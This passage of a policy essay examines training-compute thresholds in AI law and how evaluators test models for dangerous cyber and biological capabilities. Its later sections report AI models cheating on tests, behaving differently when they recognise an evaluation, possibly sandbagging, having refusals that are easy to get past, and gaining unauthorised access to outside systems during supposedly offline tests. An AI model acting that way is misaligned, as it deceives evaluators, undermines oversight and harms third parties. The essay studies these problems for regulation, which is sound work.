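Beam writes software and works through problems in English, so a regulator might ask whether it could attack a network or coach a novice through a laboratory protocol. The concern with Evo 2 would be whether it could help design a harmful organism. A similar model with as many weights and tokens, but trained on recorded speech or weather observations, would have the same total under the formula, and hardly anyone would worry about it.

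Size can also be a misleading guide to danger within a single field. In Epoch AI's data, the leading protein language models, which learn to generate protein sequences, use about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties of a protein. Epoch AI treats the two groups separately because they differ in architecture, data and computing needs. Ranking them together by compute would mostly sort them by method.

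### Are harmless twins rare?

These differences would matter little to a regulator if nearly every large run produced a dangerous model. There is a good case that this is close to true for general-purpose models.

Heim and Koessler explain that more training compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability brings more risk. They accept that each link is imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. These imperfect links are the main reason two runs of the same size can differ in danger. But many capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, can be used for good or harm, and a model that can troubleshoot a vaccine experiment contains knowledge that would also help with a pathogen.

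Cost also favors general models. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, chip rental alone cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with that much to spend will probably want a general model, which can translate as well as write code. The example of a harmless translator the size of a cyberweapon helps explain the problem, but few companies would have a reason to build one.

There is also some direct evidence that leading general models share the same risky knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote similar warnings that three leading developers gave about their general models in 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini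 2.5 Pro over the next few months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices do harm. These warnings fit this view but don't prove it, because Anthropic had only failed to rule the ability out and OpenAI was acting as a precaution.

If the reply is right, the numbers in the 40-run example should be reversed, with 36 dangerous models and 4 harmless ones. The usage data would still have a likelihood ratio of 1, but each run would have a 90 per cent chance of being dangerous before anybody looked at it. Extra scrutiny of every large run would rarely be wasted, but clearing a model would be much harder. A model that passed the same 90 per cent test would still have a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous.

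Experiments show that a developer can remove much of a model's risky biological knowledge by filtering its training data, with almost no change in the model's general scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this works because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. They doubt that filtering would work for tendencies such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that filtering seems to limit broad areas of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

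Hacking is probably harder to separate from general ability, because so much of it is ordinary programming skill. When Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge, they removed the ability to predict the text of cybersecurity papers. None of these experiments produced a model that was excellent at writing software but poor at breaking into it. Anthropic's summary of the same research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, concedes that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

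A harmless twin may also become dangerous when it is given a search tool, because a filtered model that reasons well can use the documents the tool finds, as the tests with supplied passages showed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a document could also just read it, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project, where most of the help would come from combining many sources and working out what to do next.

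The reply therefore mostly holds for the largest general-purpose models when the concern is cyberattack, but it is weaker for biology. A regulator can reasonably assume that such a model has some dangerous skills. It then needs to know how strong they are, whether the developer has removed any of them, and what safeguards apply to those that remain. Usage data don't show this either, but the regulator at least knows which models to ask about.

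The problem is greatest for specialised models, especially in biology. Epoch AI found that compute doesn't appear to be the main limit on what these models can do, and may matter even less for their potential for misuse. The availability and quality of data seem to matter more. Reported training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier AI runs.

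However, compute evidently affects how well a protein model represents proteins in general. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, reports that the ESM family of protein models learned biological structure and function without direct instruction, and that this ability grew predictably with compute. Which proteins or organisms a model represents well still depends on the data.

For example, Evo 2's developers left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of its training data. Another developer could put them back, remove an equal number of harmless ones, and train a second model with the same number of weights on the same chips. The usage records would match, but the second model would probably be much better at tasks involving viruses. The developer might not even need a full run if it built on an existing model, as 253 of the 1,196 biology models in Epoch AI's database do.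 Its usage records would then cover only the training it added.

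## How laws sort large models, and which ones they misplace

Most laws with a compute threshold use it to decide which developers must report or test their models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) calls such a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". If the filter works, developers test most of the dangerous models, along with some harmless ones.

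### A cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a law should base burdensome duties only on good measures of risk. Compute is easy to measure but is a crude guide to risk, so crossing a threshold should lead to fairly light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Test results are better evidence, and whether the developer has to take more burdensome precautions should depend on them. A law can require a few precautions before the results are in, such as stronger security for the weights, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be safe.

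Other regulators already work this way. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, it first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough assessment only if it does.

Compute also has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's capabilities can be measured only after it is built, and its effect on society only after release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, point out that measuring these later limits what a law can require. A developer that learns after release that a law applies to its model can't change how it handled the training data. They conclude that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an inexpensive initial screen, and that lawmakers shouldn't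 rely on compute alone.

The alternative is to test every model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article published the month after the governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold, argues that this would ruin start-ups. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and developers would have to run thousands of them on models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

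Testing everything would also produce many false alarms. Suppose developers release 5,000 models in a year, of which 40 are above the threshold, and 5 of the other 4,960 are dangerous. If the regulator gave those 4,960 models the test from the previous section, which is right 90 per cent of the time, it would expect to flag 4 or 5 dangerous models and about 496 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would be dangerous. Testing only the models above the threshold saves the regulator and the other developers the work of running these tests and dealing with the false alarms, but it misses all five dangerous models.

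In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good enough guide to risk, and warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but reply that her criticism lacks nuance about what thresholds are for, since a law that mainly requires reports and tests can tolerate a crude measure. That is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, because testing can clear them, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. It answers the warning about obsolescence only if regulators keep the threshold up to date.

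### Too high and too low

The network-attack model and the translator in the opening example each took about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Executive Order 14110, which the US issued in October 2023, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so neither developer would have had to report its run, and the government would have missed the dangerous model. Both runs exceed the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the translator's developer could face the same duties as the developer of the network-attack model.

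When a law covers a harmless model, the burden on the developer depends on what the law requires. Filing a notice takes little work. Under the AI Act, a developer above the threshold must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Heim and Koessler recommend attaching stricter duties to higher thresholds, so that fewer companies face them.

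A compute threshold set above the largest existing models covers only new ones, whose abilities are hardest to predict, but may miss dangerous models already in use. The executive order took this approach, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above its general threshold. The EU set its threshold at the level of the leading models of the day, so it also covers models that may already show warning signs. An even lower threshold leaves a wider margin of safety but burdens many more developers of harmless models.

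The frontier has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP since then, so a threshold of 10²⁵ is now well below it. The AI Act targets capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard, which would require the European Commission to raise the threshold over time. But better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the law is meant to track a fixed level of danger. A single threshold can't track both that level and the leading developers for long.

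### What lawmakers have added to compute

Several laws and draft rules combine compute with another test. Each test depends on a fact that somebody has to know.

| Test | Where it appears | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training compute | US executive order, EU AI Act, state laws | The developer; a compute provider can estimate it |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | US executive order | The developer, from its data |
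| Capabilities usable in malicious cyber activity | US draft rule of 2024 | Somebody who has tested the model |
| Proof that the model poses no systemic risk | EU AI Act | The developer, followed by the Commission |
| Type of output | EU guidelines of 2025 | The developer, or anyone who can use the model |
| Company revenue | California, New York and Illinois | The company, from its accounts |

#### Biological data

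The executive order had a second, much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. Developers of models above either threshold had to report their training runs, their test results and how they protected the model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A compute provider could not have applied the biological test from usage data, but the developer could have applied it easily. The test is weak because it depends on whether a model is trained on biology, not on whether it is trained on the dangerous part of biology. Evo 2, at about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, used roughly 21 times the lower threshold, and would exceed it with or without the pathogen sequences that its developers left out.

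The word "primarily" also left a gap. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses a tenth of that on biological sequences. The model meets neither test, even though its training on biology used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 90 times the lower threshold.

Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biology. Researchers have not firmly established how the capability of specialised biological tools grows with compute. These tools also need so little compute that a rule would cover a great many developers. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a training run of 10²³ FLOP would have cost around $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. They think thresholds could work better for large language models trained on biological sequences, though research on those models is also thin.

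#### The draft rule for compute providers

The Department of Commerce's draft rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made compute providers report some foreign customers' training runs. It covered large models with capabilities that could "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". The Department's examples included finding software vulnerabilities, spreading disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Almost any competent chatbot can write a deceptive email, so the list gave providers little help in separating dangerous models from the rest.

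A provider's duty to report depended on its "knowledge". The draft defined this to include awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer if a provider had wilfully avoided the facts. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, a law firm's summary, explains that the provider itself would have had to determine whether a customer might be training such a model. The draft didn't explain how to do this, or whether a provider that sells encryption it cannot open would count as wilfully avoiding the facts.

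The Secretary of Commerce was to publish binding technical conditions later, and the draft suggested that these might include a threshold for pre-training compute. A threshold would have made the rule much easier to follow, because providers can estimate compute. But they would then have reported large runs whether or not the models were dangerous, and the clause about capabilities would have added nothing they could check.

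The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, made much the same complaint in its comments on the draft. It argued that a provider that took the definition seriously would have to report every foreign customer using any AI model. It added that providers lack the means to monitor customers' jobs and the staff to judge what a model can do.

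The coalition went further and claimed that providers cannot know when customers are training a model. That may be true of a small web host, but it is too strong for large providers, given the earlier evidence on workload classification. The complaint about capabilities holds for providers of every size.

As a remedy, the coalition asked the Department to let providers rely on customers' own certificates. Customers know what they are training, but one training a model for cyberattacks has an obvious reason to lie. Honest self-assessment can fail too. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that, when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't. A certificate would still have some value, because a false one would give investigators a specific claim to disprove.

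Larger providers worried instead that the AI reports would damage the public's trust in American cloud companies, as the trade group CCIA argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). CCIA also noted that a provider with a good programme for preventing abuse could be exempted from the draft's identity checks on customers, but not from the AI reports.

The AI reports stemmed from the executive order that President Trump revoked. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted.

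#### The European presumption

The AI Act puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a general-purpose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for risk on a large scale. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can then try to show that the model does not pose such a risk, for example with results from capability evaluations.

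This is a sensible answer to the information problem, because the developer has access to the model and a reason to produce the evidence. But the Commission still has to judge evidence that an interested party has chosen, and a test may fail to find a dangerous capability because the test was weak.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can consider the number of weights, the size and quality of the dataset, benchmark results, and how many people or businesses use the model. Bommasani and colleagues add that a scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold. These powers let the EU correct both kinds of error, but somebody has to notice a small model before the Commission can act on it.

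In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. As a rough test, a model counts if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Large models built to play chess or model the weather, for example, don't count because they produce none of these outputs. A model that transcribes speech does produce text, but the guidelines exclude it too because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

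These exclusions remove some harmless models without anyone inspecting the training data, but they test how general a model is, not how dangerous it is. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, so it probably falls outside the rough test alongside the weather models. The translator in the opening example might be excluded because its task is narrow, but the developer of a model trained only to break into networks could try the same argument.

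#### Revenue

Some American states consider a developer's revenue as well as a model's training compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates. New York and Illinois have passed laws that also use both measures and take effect at the start of 2027.

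Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts and is a good measure of whether the company can afford to comply, but it is hardly evidence about the model. If two companies trained identical models, only the one with more revenue might have to publish a framework. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, so a young company with wealthy investors could pay for one long before its revenue reached $500 million. In California, such a company would still have some lighter duties.

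### Dangerous models below the line

A threshold can miss a dangerous model because the law doesn't count some of the compute that made the model capable. Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter explain that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers now rely much more on other methods.

One of these is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed numerical outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer weights and only 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Most rules count only the student's training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold.

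That ratio comes from a small model of an earlier generation, and it may not hold for frontier models. A regulator that already knows about the teacher can also ask its developer about any students. A company that distils somebody else's model is harder to identify, because its own compute use may stay below the threshold.

Reasoning training, a form of post-training in which a model learns to work through problems at length, is another source of error. A compute total that includes post-training covers it, but it can improve a model far more per operation than further pre-training would. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.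 This comparison is partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not published the compute or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

Laws may not count some other work at all. Developers use existing models to write training text, and writing it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The AI Act counts such work, but the American executive order did not. Epoch AI found that neither law counted the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Tools such as web search can also make a finished model more capable without adding to its training compute.

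Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training. They argued that later stages used comparatively little compute, and that developers repeat fine-tuning so often that counting it each time would be impractical. The first reason is now much weaker. Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the 10,500 GPUs used for its reinforcement learning each averaged more than about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second over the four weeks, a cumulative count would put the model above the threshold. Whether the law presumed a risk would then depend on the counting rule and on a utilisation figure that a provider might know only roughly.

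California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have set a second compute threshold to deal with repeated fine-tuning. As Pistillo and colleagues explain, a large model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted as a new model. Developers would not have had to redo their assessment after every small change, but a small change made with the right data can still add a dangerous skill.

#### Falling compute needs

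Even a perfect count of compute gives less protection as algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years at the slowest of these rates, and in seven months at the fastest.

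Small models are also improving. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, downloaded results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35 per cent had fallen roughly tenfold in a year. The best model averaged only 52 per cent, so 35 was a respectable score. Puri warns that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on such tests without making them much more useful.

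Puri measured the size of the models, not the compute used to train them. A model with a tenth of the weights uses the same training compute if it is trained on ten times as many tokens, by the formula in the previous section. The tenfold fall in size is therefore better evidence about who can run a capable model than about how much compute it takes to train one.

Even so, small models rarely come near the legal thresholds. Puri's study covers models with fewer than 30 billion weights. A standard model with 30 billion weights would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as many as Beam's developers used for pre-training.

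Puri estimated how much computing it would take to use such models for campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes, at scales based on real cases. Ten Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip, would be enough for even the highest estimates, and anyone could buy them second-hand for a few thousand dollars. Puri assumes that the small models are good enough for the job, but accepts that this is not fully proven. The study covers harms from fraud and manipulation, and doesn't show that a small model could help someone make a biological weapon.

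Lowering the limits would not solve this problem. Puri also measured ordinary jobs, including predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems, and each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore interfere with a great deal of normal business and research. This comparison concerns rules that restrict access to computing and mostly involves running models, so it can't show where to set a threshold for training. Requiring a short report would also disrupt much less than refusing to supply chips.

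Despite much of this evidence, there is still a case for using compute thresholds as a filter, because the most capable models tend to come from the developers who spend most on compute. Epoch AI expects this to continue, and sees thresholds as a way to choose which models deserve scrutiny. A high threshold can therefore give a regulator early warning when a dangerous capability first appears in a general-purpose model. It is much less useful later, when smaller developers can reproduce that capability with less compute, and it has never been much use for specialised biological models.

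### Avoiding the need to tell models apart

One proposal is to treat all large training runs alike, so that nobody has to decide or prove which models are dangerous. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a version in which governments would ban every training run above a set amount of compute. It is based on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025.

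Barnett argues for acting before training because a finished model is very hard to contain. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a small group of GPUs can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and one government would struggle to prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Enforcing such a ban would take a lot of surveillance. Governments would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and let other countries check that they had complied. Some of those chips may be at military sites, where governments are reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Because better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit, governments would also have to restrict research that makes AI more capable or efficient. Barnett suggests they might track researchers and interview them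 regularly about their work.

In the earlier example of 40 large runs, the ban would also stop 36 harmless models along with the 4 dangerous ones. If nearly all large general-purpose models are dangerous, those proportions are reversed and the ban looks much more reasonable. Its supporters are also concerned about catastrophic risks, and would give up many harmless models to prevent them.

Even this plan may require governments to tell dangerous models from harmless ones of the same size. Barnett thinks governments should permit some training runs, such as those in narrow, safe fields. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a permitted run was training a weather model, say, and not something else of the same size. A ban without exceptions is easier to check, but it prevents more useful work.

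The other approach is to regulate the company. Epoch AI suggests this as a way to avoid arguments over which kinds of compute to count. The regulator also doesn't have to assign each FLOP to a particular model. A law that requires a developer to have sound procedures for testing and securing everything it builds can cover distilled models, models used only inside the company, and small models with unusual skills.

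The regulator still has to choose which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures such as the number of employees. Leading AI developers can be small by that standard, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential model. A huge company in another industry, however, might come under the law because it was experimenting with AI. Combining revenue with compute, as California does, excludes the huge company, but it doesn't cover a small biology laboratory or a group that fine-tunes somebody else's model.

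Regulating companies also mostly shifts the problem of telling models apart to the developers. A developer with a safety framework has to decide which models to test, what result would count as dangerous, and what to do about it. It is much better placed to make these decisions than a compute provider or a government looking at usage records, but it has a commercial interest in what it decides.

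## Which further information would show that a model is dangerous

A verifier can learn from usage records that a run was large, and a legal threshold gives it a reason to ask questions. It needs more information to judge whether the model is dangerous, and each addition requires someone to give up some secrecy. The table starts with information a compute provider could request from a customer at sign-up and ends with a full copy of the model.

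| What the verifier sees | What it adds about danger | What it exposes | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and stated purpose | A reason to look at some customers first | Business plans | Customers can lie, and honest ones can lose control of a model |
| Architecture and training settings | The type of model, and a check on its declared size | Engineering know-how | Harmful and harmless models can share both |
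| Description or sample of the training data | Signs of hazardous subjects | Data sources, some personal data | Small collections are easy to miss |
| All the training data | Everything the model could have read | Trade secrets, personal data, evidence for copyright suits | Abilities don't follow reliably from content |
| Answers to queries put to the trained model | What the model can do | Abilities of an unreleased product | Weak tests miss abilities |
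| The weights | What the model can do after modification, and how it works inside | The whole model, which a thief could run | Testers can still miss abilities |

Letting a verifier query a model usually reveals less of the developer's secret information than handing over its data, and the model's answers are much better evidence of danger. The amount of secret information exposed therefore doesn't rise steadily down the table.

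### From the customer's name to the full dataset

A customer's identity and stated purpose help a verifier decide whom to investigate first. A hospital that wants to train a model on X-rays deserves less attention than an unknown company that gives no reason for renting 20,000 chips. But anyone can invent a purpose, and even a true one is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because a security firm could train a model to find software flaws for legitimate reasons and someone could then steal it.

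A verifier can use architecture and training settings to check the developer's account. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what companies could tell governments about a large run, including its dates, compute, data and expected capability. Scaling laws relate compute, data and capability, so inconsistent figures would prompt further questions. For example, if a developer declares 100 billion weights and 8 trillion training tokens, six operations per weight per token gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute provider measured 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half of the compute is unexplained. The developer may have run experiments or restarted a failed run, but the verifier can ask about the gap. However, if the provider's estimate is uncertain by a factor of three, a twofold gap may just be measurement error.

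Companies may regard even the dates and the compute total as commercially sensitive, because competitors could use them to work out release plans and costs. They are even warier of describing their data. Belfield mentions the advantage of owning good data that rivals don't know about, and the allegation that openness would reveal copyrighted material and help people sue. A description of the data gives a government its first real evidence about the model's subject matter. If the data include biological sequences, for example, the model may have biological abilities that somebody could misuse.

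A developer can describe its data falsely, so a verifier might ask to draw a random sample. Whether the sample reveals hazardous material depends on how rare that material is. If one document in 400 is about virology, roughly as in Roland and colleagues' experiments, a sample of 1,000 documents will miss the subject about 8 per cent of the time. If the proportion is one in a million, the same sample will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, and the verifier would need about 3 million documents for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one on virology. At that proportion, a dataset of 17.3 trillion tokens, with 1,000 tokens a document, would still contain about 17,000 virology documents, a large collection for a specialist subject.

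A verifier that has the full dataset no longer needs to rely on a sample, but it has to search all the data. Software would have to do this, because a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 100,000 years to read 17.3 trillion tokens. Somebody would also have to decide what the software should look for.

In 2026, Anthropic missed a case in a search of its own records, even though it had complete access to them and a fairly clear idea of what it was looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. While gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models,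 it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An inspector looking for text that might teach a model something dangerous would have a much less clear idea of what to look for.

Full access to the data also affects people who have no dealings with the developer, because a dataset collected from the internet contains personal information about many of them.

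### Whether oversight needs the data

Lu's premise was that somebody has to look at the data. A related article in Tech Policy Press argues that regulators should judge AI systems by how people intend to use them, and that training data is a more accurate guide to the risk from those uses than compute is. The experiments with matched models support that comparison. But compute is a weak guide to risk, so it is more useful to compare reading the data with testing the model.

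Training data is good evidence of a developer's intent. A developer that has collected thousands of attacks on power-station software, each labelled by how much damage it did, can't easily claim to be building a translation model. Inspecting the data is also the most direct way to check a developer's claim that it removed something, such as the genetic sequences of viruses. Inspectors can do this before training starts, when there is no model to test.

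Pre-training text is poor evidence of a model's ability. Belfield accepts that even with companies' and governments' best efforts, nobody can perfectly predict a model's capabilities from its compute, data and training time. A model can learn much of its hacking skill from ordinary programming text, and reinforcement learning can then improve that skill through practice on tasks that a reader of the pre-training text would never see. Chen and colleagues had full access to their data, and one of their filters still backfired.

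Whether a verifier needs to see the training data depends on what the law prohibits. If the offence is training a model in order to attack networks, the data may be essential evidence, along with emails and contracts. If the law prohibits models that can attack networks, whatever their developers intended, a verifier can test for that ability without reading the data.

Knowing something about the training data still helps an evaluator interpret the test. If the data included the test's questions and answers, the model may score well from memory. The evaluator should also suspect the test if a model trained on a great deal of virology scores badly on that subject. But the evaluator can ask the developer specific questions about whether the data included such material, which exposes far less than a copy of the dataset.

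### How a capability evaluation works

Evaluators first decide what a dangerous ability would look like in practice. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for classifying models by risk. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI set out two cybersecurity conditions, either of which would place a model at the highest level, Critical. A model meets the first if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It meets the second if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

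The evaluators then design tasks that simulate the real activity. They might set up an isolated copy of a company network, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and record how far it gets. They repeat each task because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. Developers usually switch off the released product's safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Experts then compare the results with the original definition.

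OpenAI's ratings from 2026 show that such tests can separate models in ways that matter to a regulator. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and a sister model, Terra, could find vulnerabilities and build parts of an attack, but could not on their own complete an attack on a well-defended target. It rated both models High, which is below Critical. In August, after several days of tests on the then unreleased Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra.

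OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest models, rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) mostly finds these ratings plausible, though he is not certain that the models fall short of Critical in biology.

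Biology is harder to test because nobody can responsibly ask a model to make a pathogen and see whether it works, so evaluators use substitutes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one by Sequitur Research that measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The task was to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results.

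In another test, Bio-Probe, a model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI obtained 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But 21 experiments are very few, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory. If each experiment supplied one yes-or-no question, someone flipping a coin would get at least 14 right about 9 per cent of the time.

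An evaluator can do most of this work by querying a model that stays on the developer's computers. When testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals, in this way. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

An evaluator who holds the model's weights can also train it further to see what a determined user could make of it, and can examine its internal activity. But a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who stole it from the evaluator would have the product of the whole training run. The developer can reduce that risk by doing the further training or internal examination itself, at the evaluator's request, but the evaluator then has to trust the results. Evaluating the model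 inside protected hardware might avoid this problem.

### Why a clean result proves less than a bad one

Breaking into a well-defended test network shows that a model has the ability to do so, but failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the evaluators may have given it the wrong tools, phrased the task badly or stopped too early. Evaluators use the term elicitation for getting a model to show its full ability, and a test with poor elicitation underestimates the danger.

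METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some that no earlier public model had solved, and METR concluded that the tasks could not establish a limit. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

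Test results also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model completes a certain attack 2 per cent of the time. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has an 82 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, while an attacker who makes 200 has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Evaluators' working conditions are therefore important. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers in July 2026 were getting days with a model instead of weeks, often through a single connection with capped use that they shared with other testers. One evaluation company had been asked for a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

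Models can also distort their test results by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, and its ability score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as successes would overstate the model's ability at the intended task, while counting them as failures could miss problems it was able to solve without cheating. A regulator worried about hacking could also learn something from a model's skill at breaking into the test.

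Another problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. By Anthropic's measure, which draws on a model's internal activity, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, cites these figures and complains that the company barely estimates how much behaviour changes as a result. A quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the change can be large. In one test environment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. Mentioning the benchmark hardly affected the previous version,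 Fable 5.1.

Those experiments concern honesty, and peralice stresses that the results are tentative. Better behaviour under observation does not necessarily mean that a model has hidden a dangerous skill, but a model that recognises a test could in principle do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raises this possibility about GPT-6.2 Astra, though he has no direct evidence of it. The model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and scored slightly lower on some biology tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists this possibility among its limitations. OpenAI added in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

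Finally, a verifier needs test results with the model's safeguards both on and off. Tests with safeguards on measure the risk from ordinary users of the service, while tests with them off measure the risk if somebody steals the weights, the developer publishes them, or a user gets past the refusals. OpenAI had to adjust the refusals of both GPT-6.2 models because they were easier to get past than before. The verifier may also need to repeat the tests when the developer adds tools or trains the model further, since the results describe the model as it was when tested.

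### What evaluators have seen in practice

METR's work with Anthropic during 2026 covers several levels of access. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model for ten business days, received Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one employee. METR based its conclusions mainly on what Anthropic told it, supplemented by a few tests of its own.

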